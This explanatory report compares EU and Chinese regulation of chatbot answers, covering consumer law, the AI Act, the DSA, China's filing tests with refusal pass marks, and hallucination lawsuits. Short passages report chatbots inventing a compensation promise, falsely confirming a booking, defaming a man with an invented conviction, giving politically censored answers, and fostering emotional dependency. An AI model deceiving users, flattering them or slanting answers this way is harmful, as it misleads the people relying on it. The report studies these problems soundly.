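The European Union has more freedom than US governments to regulate speech, but its consumer law covers only commercial practices, so it rarely applies to a chatbot's political leanings. Two newer laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, are more relevant because they require some large companies to consider how their products affect elections and fundamental rights.

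### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The nearest EU counterpart of Section 5 is the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Each member state has written it into national law and enforces it through its own authorities. It applies only to commercial practices, which the European Union defines as conduct by a trader "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". An authority can show that a practice is unfair in four ways:

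1. It is a misleading action, meaning that it gives false information about something such as the product's main characteristics or price, or presents true information in a way that is likely to deceive.
2. It is a misleading omission, meaning that it leaves out or obscures material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision.
3. It is aggressive, meaning that it puts pressure on consumers through harassment, coercion or undue influence.
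4. It falls short of professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader.

In each case, the practice must also be likely to cause the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The only exceptions are blacklisted practices, which are always illegal, as EU Monitor explains.

The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If a trader can foresee that a practice will affect a group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the authority considers an average member of that group instead. The FTC makes a similar adjustment for advertisements aimed at children.

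A transactional decision includes deciding whether to buy, keep or pay for a product. The European Commission's 2021 guidance extends the term to deciding to continue using an online service, so the decision need not involve money and free chatbots are covered.

The professional diligence test has no exact US counterpart. Like the US ban on unfairness, it can apply to a company that has promised nothing, but it does not require proof of substantial injury.

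### What the directive can reach in a chatbot

A false claim that a chatbot is politically neutral could be a misleading action, and courts and authorities can require traders to provide evidence for their factual claims. The blacklist bans search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking, and this ban could cover a chatbot that recommends hotels. A chatbot that pressed a lonely user not to cancel a subscription might be using undue influence.

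A chatbot's opinion of a politician mostly falls outside the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive because it may affect how a reader votes but probably not what they buy. The directive's introduction limits it to practices "directly related to influencing consumers' transactional decisions" and leaves rules on taste and decency to the member states. The EU's Court of Justice also read the directive narrowly in *RLvS* (2013), holding that it did not cover a newspaper publisher's failure to label sponsored articles, because the articles promoted the sponsors' products and not the newspaper.

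An official could reasonably argue that a chatbot's answers are the product, so slanted answers are part of its "supply" under the definition. But the official would need evidence that people would have chosen differently if they had known about the slant. Missouri lacked such evidence when it complained about rankings of Trump.

The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, proposed extending the definition of commercial practices to all the influences, designs and interactions that a "citizen-consumer" encounters online. This definition could cover many of the answers AI models give to political questions, and consumer authorities would then have to decide which political influences are unfair.

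### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, opened a case on 2 April 2025 against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. According to AGCM's decision, the complaint was that the companies had not told users clearly enough that the chatbot could hallucinate (AGCM, 2025).

DeepSeek replied that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it had already warned its users. A line below the chat box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar line appeared in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine. Both were in English, even for people who wrote in Italian. DeepSeek also pointed out that its service was free and that it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy.

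The company then offered four commitments:

- It would put a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box and on the sign-up page, telling users that AI generates the answers and that they should always check them for inaccuracies.
- It would add a further notice in Italian to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
- It would translate its terms of service into Italian and link to them from the notices.
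- It would try to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and giving it access to current outside sources.

AGCM accepted the commitments on 16 December 2025 and made them binding, without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out. If it fails to comply, it faces a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated failures could lead to a suspension of its business for up to 30 days.

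The case undermines an argument that ICLE made to the FTC. ICLE cited DeepSeek's phrase "for your reference only" as one of the warnings that lower consumers' expectations of accuracy. AGCM considered a nearly identical phrase too generic and preferred a notice that told people what might be wrong and what to do about it. But AGCM did not test either notice on consumers, and its decision does not establish that the new notice changes how people use the chatbot.

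The notices are easy to check, but an investigator would have trouble proving that DeepSeek had fallen short of its promise to reduce hallucinations, because AGCM's decision gives no starting rate or target. AGCM said that the notices alone would have been enough to resolve its complaint.

AGCM did not challenge DeepSeek's political censorship. Users would not learn about deliberate censorship from a warning that answers "may contain inaccuracies". An authority could treat failure to disclose the censorship as a misleading omission if it could show that the information would have affected people's decision to use the chatbot.

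AGCM has since closed two similar cases, also with commitments and without finding an infringement. One concerned the French developer Mistral and ended on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Market Authority closed investigation into Mistral AI “Le Chat*. The other concerned NOVA AI, a Turkish company's app that gives access to several other companies' chatbots. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reported that NOVA AI would also make clear that it only provides a single interface to those chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. AGCM therefore treated a Chinese, a French and a Turkish company in much the same way, without having to decide which chatbot answers were right.

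### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would apply in every member state without national legislation. It would keep the directive's main rules and add others on manipulative design, influencers, subscriptions and addictive features. The added rules would cover only commercial practices, so the proposal would not extend consumer law to political influence in general.

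The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposed Digital Fairness Act, so the 2005 directive remains the law for now. The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A companion proposal would let the Commission itself investigate large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

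Three parts of the proposal could affect chatbots. It would ban traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also widen the definition of vulnerability to include a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement, which might cover a recently bereaved person who confides in a companion chatbot. The third part covers AI agents that shop for consumers. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, users would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds, or none. Sellers of these agents would also have to make disclosures, so that the agents do not become "double agents". This resembles the FTC's concern about steering, but it applies to purchases, where consumer law is better established.

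*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) left open whether the proposal would protect people well when they use AI agents. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC had asked for a more basic change, a definition of the average consumer that recognises that anyone can be vulnerable online.

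### Manipulation and systemic risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require a link to a purchase. Article 5 bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
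4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a harmful way. Violating either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A vote is a decision, so Article 5 could in principle apply to political manipulation. The case would be strong against a chatbot that deliberately told one party's supporters that their polling station had closed, but not against one that merely described a party more warmly, because a warm description is not obviously a manipulative technique. The regulator would also have to identify the harm, and it could hardly call a vote for the favoured party harmful without taking sides.

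The act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers must document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Examples in the act's introduction include harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Much of this language is open to political dispute. A conservative and a progressive could both call a chatbot's answers about gender a risk to fundamental rights but object to opposite answers.

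A code of practice published in July 2025 narrows the problem. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. It names four systemic risks that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Only manipulation is closely related to the dispute over political values. The code describes it as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which is more than an ordinary slant. Developers must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

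In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. It did not change the start dates of the rules that matter most for chatbots.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
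| Duties for high-risk systems, including those intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The high-risk category covers tools built to sway voters, but not an ordinary chatbot that answers a question about an election.

### The Digital Services Act and civic discourse

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including any "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover if they do not.

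It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary. Two Italian authorities disagreed about this in the DeepSeek case. AGCM asked the communications regulator, AGCom, for an opinion, but AGCom declined, saying that the matter fell within its own powers under the DSA because DeepSeek works like a search engine based on generative AI.

AGCM tested that comparison by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both services. Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida with a similar title, while DeepSeek generated a reply saying it was well and asking how the user was. DeepSeek searched the web only if the user switched on that function, and sometimes not even then. AGCM also found that AGCom had not shown DeepSeek to be an intermediary service, which a search engine must be under the DSA. The AI Act provides only that AI systems *may* be offered as intermediary services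 or parts of them.

AGCM has the better argument about chatbots that answer from their training, but AGCom's view is more plausible for chatbots that search the web and summarise what they find. The duty to assess risks applies more clearly when a company builds a chatbot into a platform that the DSA already covers. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot to its platform.

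The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights limits what the Commission can demand under either act. Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the right to receive information without interference by public authorities. Article 21 bans discrimination on grounds that include "political or any other opinion", a ground that Colorado's law on AI discrimination left out. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states when they apply EU law, so a user could not ordinarily use it to sue a company over a slanted answer. But a company could invoke it in court if the Commission tried to make a chatbot favour one party. Courts may uphold restrictions on expression that are lawful and proportionate, so European governments have more room to restrict speech than American ones have under *Alvarez*.

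### The FTC chairman's letters of August 2025

On 21 August 2025, Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that complying with foreign laws could put them in breach of Section 5. In its announcement, the FTC named Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Signal and X among the recipients. It did not name OpenAI or Anthropic, but several of the recipients develop AI models.

Ferguson's template letter, published by the FTC, cites the DSA and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act. It makes two main arguments:

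- A company that promises secure or encrypted communications may deceive its customers if it weakens its security for a foreign government.
- A company may deceive Americans if it censors them to satisfy a foreign government, because they "do not reasonably expect to be censored to appease a foreign power". Failing to disclose the reason prominently may deceive them further.

Ferguson added that either practice might also be unfair. He asked the companies to contact his office by 28 August to arrange a meeting.

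Ferguson's argument about encryption is much stronger because it starts from a promise. He could cite an FTC case against Zoom, which had advertised end-to-end encryption but provided something weaker. For censorship, he quoted no promise and cited no survey of what Americans expect. In the steering proposal a year later, he again inferred a promise from the nature of the product.

Ferguson wrote that companies might apply one policy worldwide because it is simpler, even where the foreign law does not require it. That commercial incentive is real, and it is a particular problem for AI models. A chatbot's developer can use a different filter or system prompt in each country, just as a social network can hide a post in Germany and leave it up in Texas. But if the developer retrains the model to reduce a risk under the AI Act, it may well sell the same retrained model to Americans.

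That would not necessarily mislead anyone. Retraining a model to stop it from helping people build weapons is unlikely to disappoint a reasonable American customer. If a developer had trained its model to avoid criticism of EU policy and concealed this, Ferguson would have a better case. Even then, the company could comply with both European and American law by telling its American customers what it had done.

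The European Commission responded to the wider American campaign, not to Ferguson's legal theory. On 26 August, after President Trump threatened sanctions over European digital rules, it denied that the DSA amounted to censorship or targeted American companies, according to TechRadar's *EU rejects claims of censorship targeting US tech giants* (2025). PYMNTS reported that the Commission called regulating economic activity within the EU a sovereign right. Two days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the accusations "complete nonsense", according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* (2025).

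The sovereignty argument justifies rules about what companies show Europeans, but it does not address Ferguson's complaint that Americans may receive the same treatment without being told.

### Does the EU impose an ideology?

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee (2025) accused European regulators of "targeting core political speech" and forcing companies to censor it worldwide. Their second report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), cites a subpoena that the committee sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025.

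*Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, by House Judiciary Democrats, compares the DSA with American laws against child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement. The comparison is incomplete because European countries also ban some speech that the First Amendment protects, such as Holocaust denial in Germany, and platforms must deal with it once they are notified. The DSA's duty to assess risks to civic discourse can also involve lawful speech.

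The Republican account is incomplete too. The DSA lets users challenge a platform's decisions, and Regnier said that it had helped them reverse millions of unjustified removals, according to CADE's *Brussels rebukes US over claims of EU censorship*. That figure shows that appeals work for many people, but it leaves out lawful speech that platforms removed and users did not appeal.

These laws express values, including equality, human dignity and the protection of children, but none of them prescribes what a chatbot must say about immigration, taxes or Donald Trump. Some officials apply those values openly. When the Commission proposed its EU Kids Act in September 2026, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Although many parents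 would welcome that rule, it reflects a judgement about what kinds of relationship are good for children.

The vaguer duties leave more to the judgment of the people who apply them. Suppose the DSA covers a popular chatbot, and its developer tests it before a national election. The developer finds that when people ask about immigration, the chatbot mentions economic benefits in 80 percent of its answers and pressure on housing in 40 percent. The developer has to decide whether this harms civic discourse. It could train the model to mention both equally often, which some people would call balance. It could instead ask economists how strong the evidence is for each effect, and leave the answers unchanged if they reflect that evidence. Or it could have the chatbot decline to discuss immigration until after the vote, which would withhold information when voters most want it.

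The DSA does not specify which of these is right. The developer decides first, but the Commission can reject its decision as inadequate, so a cautious company will try to guess what the Commission wants. This gives officials influence over political answers even if they never order a change. But the wording does not favour one side. A nationalist party could cite "civic discourse" to complain that the chatbot plays down the costs of immigration, and a pro-immigration party could cite it to object if the developer made the two figures equal.

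## China's rules on the values in AI answers, and Chinese models abroad

Chinese regulators openly state the values they want in AI answers. Their published documents list forbidden content and set a minimum number of test questions and a pass mark, whereas developers in Europe may have to guess what the European Commission considers good for civic discourse. The same Chinese documents also contain rules on accuracy, discrimination and emotional manipulation that consumer agencies anywhere would recognize.

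### Article 4 of the Interim Measures

The main text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 tells providers to:

1. uphold the "core socialist values" and not generate banned content
2. prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, religious belief, sex, occupation and health
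3. respect intellectual property and business ethics
4. respect other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy
5. take effective measures to make services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable

The core socialist values are twelve official ideals, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. Few people would object to most of these words, but in China the Communist Party decides what they mean. The banned content is more specific and includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, "fake and harmful information", and anything that harms the nation's image. A true statement can harm the nation's image, so the first duty can conflict with the fifth.

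A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that builds a model and never offers it there is exempt. The government can block foreign services that break the rules.

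### Filing

A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing", in which the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. A company that only connects its app to a model someone else has filed can register locally.

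Companies had filed 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in *China Daily*. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, plus 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each live app must prominently display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. Chinese users can therefore see that a model has been through the process, but not which answers changed as a result.

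### The test behind the filing

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, first set out the technical requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The "T" in its number means that it is a recommended standard, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University, doubt that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

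The standard lists 31 risks in five categories.

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating others' rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy |
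| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance |

Developers must first reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first four categories. Inspectors then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Developers who use foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, which the standard does not define.

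The finished model faces three tests, using banks of questions that the developer writes and updates at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

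Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with 1,000 questions from the first bank, and reviewers find 930 of the answers acceptable. An automated check of another 1,000 finds 918 acceptable. Both results pass. The chatbot also passes the next test by refusing 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97 percent. But it fails the last one because it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 8 percent.

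The third bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse every question that mentions Chinese politics. Suppose the company retrains its chatbot to be less cautious. The chatbot now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it also refuses only 282 (94 percent) of those it should refuse, so it fails the second test instead. The company has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart. It also has to teach the model acceptable answers to political questions, because an unacceptable answer would count against it in the first test.

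The standard gives no official list of questions, so developers still have to guess which answers are allowed. It defines accuracy partly by whether an answer fits "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". In a country that restricts what people may publish about politics, an answer can fit mainstream perception and still be false.

The developer needs only 50 questions on each political risk in a bank of 2,000, or 2.5 percent of the total. Because the 90 percent mark is an average, a model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about separatism and still pass the first test. Passing would not make those answers lawful, because the Interim Measures have no 10 percent allowance.

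### Invented answers in Chinese courts

China's consumer protection law gives people a right to accurate information about the goods and services they buy or use, and forbids businesses from misleading them. This resembles the American rule on deception. But the best-known Chinese rulings on invented chatbot answers have relied on the Civil Code and the Interim Measures.

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got wrong information about its campus. The chatbot's replies included a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) if the information was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in December. This was China's first case on liability for AI hallucinations, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*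 (2026).

The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot form a legal intention and nobody had programmed this one to offer compensation. That reasoning would be a problem for Utah in its case against Snap, where the state quotes a chatbot's assurance that it was safe to use. The court also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault.

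In deciding fault, the court applied a stricter standard to illegal content than to inaccurate content. Providers must strictly review output for illegal content. For accuracy, Article 4 requires only "effective measures", so a provider can defend itself by warning users prominently and using the industry's normal methods to reduce errors. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the approach as strict on transparency as well as illegal content, but pragmatic on accuracy.

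The court counted the model's completion of the required filing and assessments as evidence of the company's care. More than half of the 31 risks in the current standard concern socialist values or discrimination, and gross inaccuracy is a listed risk only for certain sensitive services. A company can therefore cite a largely political and social assessment to help defend itself against a complaint about a wrong address.

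A court in Nanjing, by contrast, ruled against a company whose AI answer had damaged a man's reputation. The man, surnamed Li, had searched for his own name on the company's search app. The answer displayed his photograph with a false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. The court ordered the company to apologise in writing, according to a *Workers' Daily* report that the financial site CFi republished as *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026). The court reasoned that the company had produced and published the answer, since its system had gathered, processed and displayed the information, and so owed a higher duty of care.

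These cases do not address ordinary consumers who lose a little time or money. In May 2026 a diner in Zhenjiang asked an AI app to book a restaurant table. The app confirmed the booking and told the diner what to say on arrival, although it could not contact restaurants. *Legal Daily* described the incident in *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026). When the newspaper later tried the app, it said it could not make bookings. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom the newspaper interviewed, argued that a company cannot use "hallucination" as a defense if it was careless or led users to rely on the answer unreasonably. An American regulator could reach the same result by treating the confirmation as a false claim about what the product does.

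Chinese courts have also punished more conventional deception. Jiang's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (2026) reports that a Hangzhou court ordered two AI providers to pay 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements. The court applied the law on unfair competition and awarded the money to the social media platform where the posts appeared.

### Flattery and subversion in one list

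Chinese regulators were combining consumer protection with political control before chatbots became popular. Their 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to file with regulators any algorithm that can influence public opinion. The same rules forbid companies from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The generative AI standard includes both tests for subversive content and a rule that it must take users no more than about four clicks to stop a company from training on their conversations.

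The combination is most striking in the 2026 rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets them out article by article. Article 8 forbids providers to:

- generate content that incites subversion, violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", a term officials use for challenges to the Party's account of history
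- encourage or glorify suicide and self-harm
- cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependency, at the cost of their real relationships
- manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests

The third ban addresses the problem that 42 American attorneys general raised in their letter on sycophantic chatbots, but it applies regardless of what the company has promised. The rules also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and require companies to remind users who show signs of dependence, every two hours, how long they have been talking. Training data must comply with socialist core values.

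The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone is harmed, but regulators can also shut down a service. Two large chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, withdrew their custom agents the day the rules took effect, according to *Science and Technology Daily* in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). Users had created many of these agents and given them personalities and long-term memories. Doubao attributed the change to a product adjustment, but an academic interviewed by the newspaper linked it to the risks of those features.

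Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compares a draft of these rules with laws in New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). In Xin's account, American law treats AI as a value-neutral tool, lets adults decide how close to get to it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law, according to Xin, treats users as vulnerable and calls for designers to build values in. The contrast is useful but overstated, since the attorneys general also asked companies to change how chatbots treat adults.

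A democracy could copy China's ban on emotional manipulation without copying its ban on political dissent. Chinese companies can't follow only the first, because the same authorities enforce both and "catering excessively" is as open to interpretation as "historical nihilism".

### What the rules do to the answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers. A model can refuse this often and still meet the standard's 5 percent limit, because the researchers chose sensitive questions, while the limit applies to developers' own lists of questions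 that a model should answer. Some of the models were several years old, so the figures may not describe current ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives. CAISI is an American agency assessing a foreign competitor, and it had to decide which narratives were misleading. The ratio also doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter these narratives. But the result agrees with that of Pan and Xu, who used a different method.

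Neither comparison alone shows whether a Chinese company trained its model to avoid a subject or added a filter that blocks the answer afterwards. *Wired* distinguished between the two in January 2025 by testing DeepSeek's R1 model in the company's own app, on another company's servers and on a reporter's computer. The bluntest refusals occurred only in DeepSeek's app, which suggests a filter. Versions running elsewhere were more likely to discuss forbidden subjects, but some of their answers still followed the government's line.

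The standard encourages developers to do both. Its 90 percent test applies to the model's output before any other processing, so filtering that output cannot make a failing model pass. The company must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

Someone in Ohio who uses a Chinese company's hosted chatbot may encounter both the training and the filter. If an American company downloads the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, and runs them on its own servers, it avoids the filter but keeps the training, which it can then try to change. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Adding an instruction to the system prompt costs less than retraining but may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues found that a lean instilled at both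 stages of training was hard to override afterwards.

### An undisclosed slant sold to Americans

A Chinese developer that hides its model's political training from American customers looks like an ideal case for the FTC's theory of steering. The developer intended the slant, which makes some answers worse, and few users would expect it. Ferguson's argument that Americans do not expect companies to censor them "to appease a foreign power" also fits this case much better than it fits the European laws he was criticising.

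Chinese law does not require models to slant their answers in America. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer could in principle train a separate model for export, but selling one model everywhere is cheaper. The slant therefore starts with the state's rules, but keeping it abroad is partly a commercial decision, much like a company's decision to apply European rules worldwide.

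The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) asked the FTC to cover foreign influence explicitly. Its comment is mainly about American models and never mentions DeepSeek. FDD argues that governments such as China's and Russia's publish large amounts of free material online, which developers collect for training and chatbots retrieve when they search the web. It calls doing this deliberately "model grooming". FDD's own research found state-aligned media overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. It also cites a 2026 study in *Nature*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, as evidence that models cover countries with little press freedom more favourably.

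FDD wants the FTC to treat undisclosed influence of this kind as a material omission and to require a label when an answer relies heavily on an adversarial state's sources. It compares this to the FTC's rule that people who endorse a product must disclose their connections to the seller. FDD argues that listing the sources is not enough, because the Pew Research Center found that users click on a source cited in a search engine's AI summary only 1 percent of the time.

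The comparison with endorsements is weak. A paid endorser knows about the payment, but a developer whose model was trained on state media from the open web has no arrangement with that state and may not know which articles affected an answer. FDD's label would work better for chatbots that search the web, because the developer has a record of the pages the chatbot retrieved. It would do little about a model trained to avoid a subject, since a refusal or an omission has no source to label.

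FDD says such labels would not require companies to judge whether foreign information is true, but companies would still have to decide which governments are adversaries. FDD's list of countries that try to influence models includes Turkey, a NATO ally, and Qatar, which hosts a major American air base. The FTC could avoid disputes over which countries are adversaries by requiring companies only to name the state that controls a source.

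### The reply from *Zhang v. Baidu*

The strongest objection to treating the slant itself as illegal comes from a lawsuit against Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Pro-democracy activists in New York sued because Baidu's results in the United States left out their writing, allegedly to satisfy the Chinese government. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014, holding that applying New York's public accommodations law to the search results would interfere with Baidu's editorial discretion. In a passage ICLE quotes, the judge wrote that there is a "strong argument" that the First Amendment protects search results from most "civil liability and government regulation".

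The court stressed that a search engine selects information, judges its relevance and decides where to put it. The Nanjing court relied on similar facts to reach the opposite kind of result, holding a search company responsible for an AI answer because it had gathered and processed the information. That company appears to have been Baidu too. A video report by the Sina account 第一帮帮团, *AI凭空编造获刑信息，平台竟回应AI幻觉难以避免？* (2026), says Baidu lost a case over an AI answer that invented a conviction for a lawyer. The two rulings are compatible, since American law also allows people to sue publishers for defamation.

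*Zhang* would be less useful to a company accused of false advertising. The activists objected to what Baidu left out, and their claim under the public accommodations law did not depend on Baidu having promised complete results. If a Chinese company advertised "uncensored answers on every subject" in the United States, the FTC could challenge the advertisement without ordering the company to change its answers.

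The ruling also comes from one trial court, and later developments make it less secure. Justice Barrett wrote in her *Moody* opinion that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, and suggested that foreign control over a platform's editorial decisions might affect how courts treat a law that overrides those decisions. A company in Hangzhou might therefore have less protection than Baidu received.

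American users would keep their own right to receive the answers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad, including a copy of the *Peking Review*, unless the addressee asked for it. The government has more freedom to require disclosure than to block material. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a case about Canadian films on nuclear war and acid rain, the Court upheld a law that classed some foreign films as "political propaganda" and required their distributors to disclose where they came from. A factual notice about who trained a model would have a better chance in court than a ban.

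### American companies that build on Chinese weights

Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese model and sells it as a history tutor. A student asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989. The tutor answers with a paragraph about social stability and leaves out that soldiers killed protesters. The American company did not train the model to do this and may never have tested it on that question.

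If the company advertised "complete and unbiased history", its ignorance would not help, because it would have had no evidence for the claim. It could probably have found the problem by asking the model a hundred questions about modern China. The case would resemble IntelliVision, and the FTC would not need its theory of steering.

If the company advertised only "your study partner", the case would be much harder. The FTC's proposal concerns companies that intentionally design a system to produce worse answers. Only the Chinese developer did that here, and it made no promise to the student. It may have published the weights for free under a licence that disclaims any warranty, and an American agency would struggle to enforce an order against it. The FTC's theory could therefore fail to cover either company, even though the student received the kind of answer the agency wants to prevent.

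The American company's legal position would change once it learned that its history tutor leaves out central events. Such a tutor is arguably unfit for its purpose, so the FTC could argue that selling it without a warning misleads customers. The omission would hardly matter to someone who bought a mathematics tutor built on the same weights.

A notice reading "Built on a Chinese model" would be accurate but not very informative. It would also apply to a model the company had successfully retrained, so customers might assume a slant that was no longer there. The company could tell them more by reporting its own results, such as "In our tests, this tutor declined or evaded 31 of 100 questions about Chinese history since 1949."

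## How political slant is measured and what a claim of neutrality can mean

A seller that reports how many questions its history tutor declined has made a claim that anyone can check by asking the same questions. "Politically neutral" is harder to check, because customers could reasonably take it to mean at least four things:

1. The chatbot gets the facts right, whichever party they help.
2. It treats mirrored requests alike, so a conservative and a progressive who ask for the same kind of help get answers of the same quality.
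3. Its answers seem balanced to the people who read them.
4. It does not take sides.

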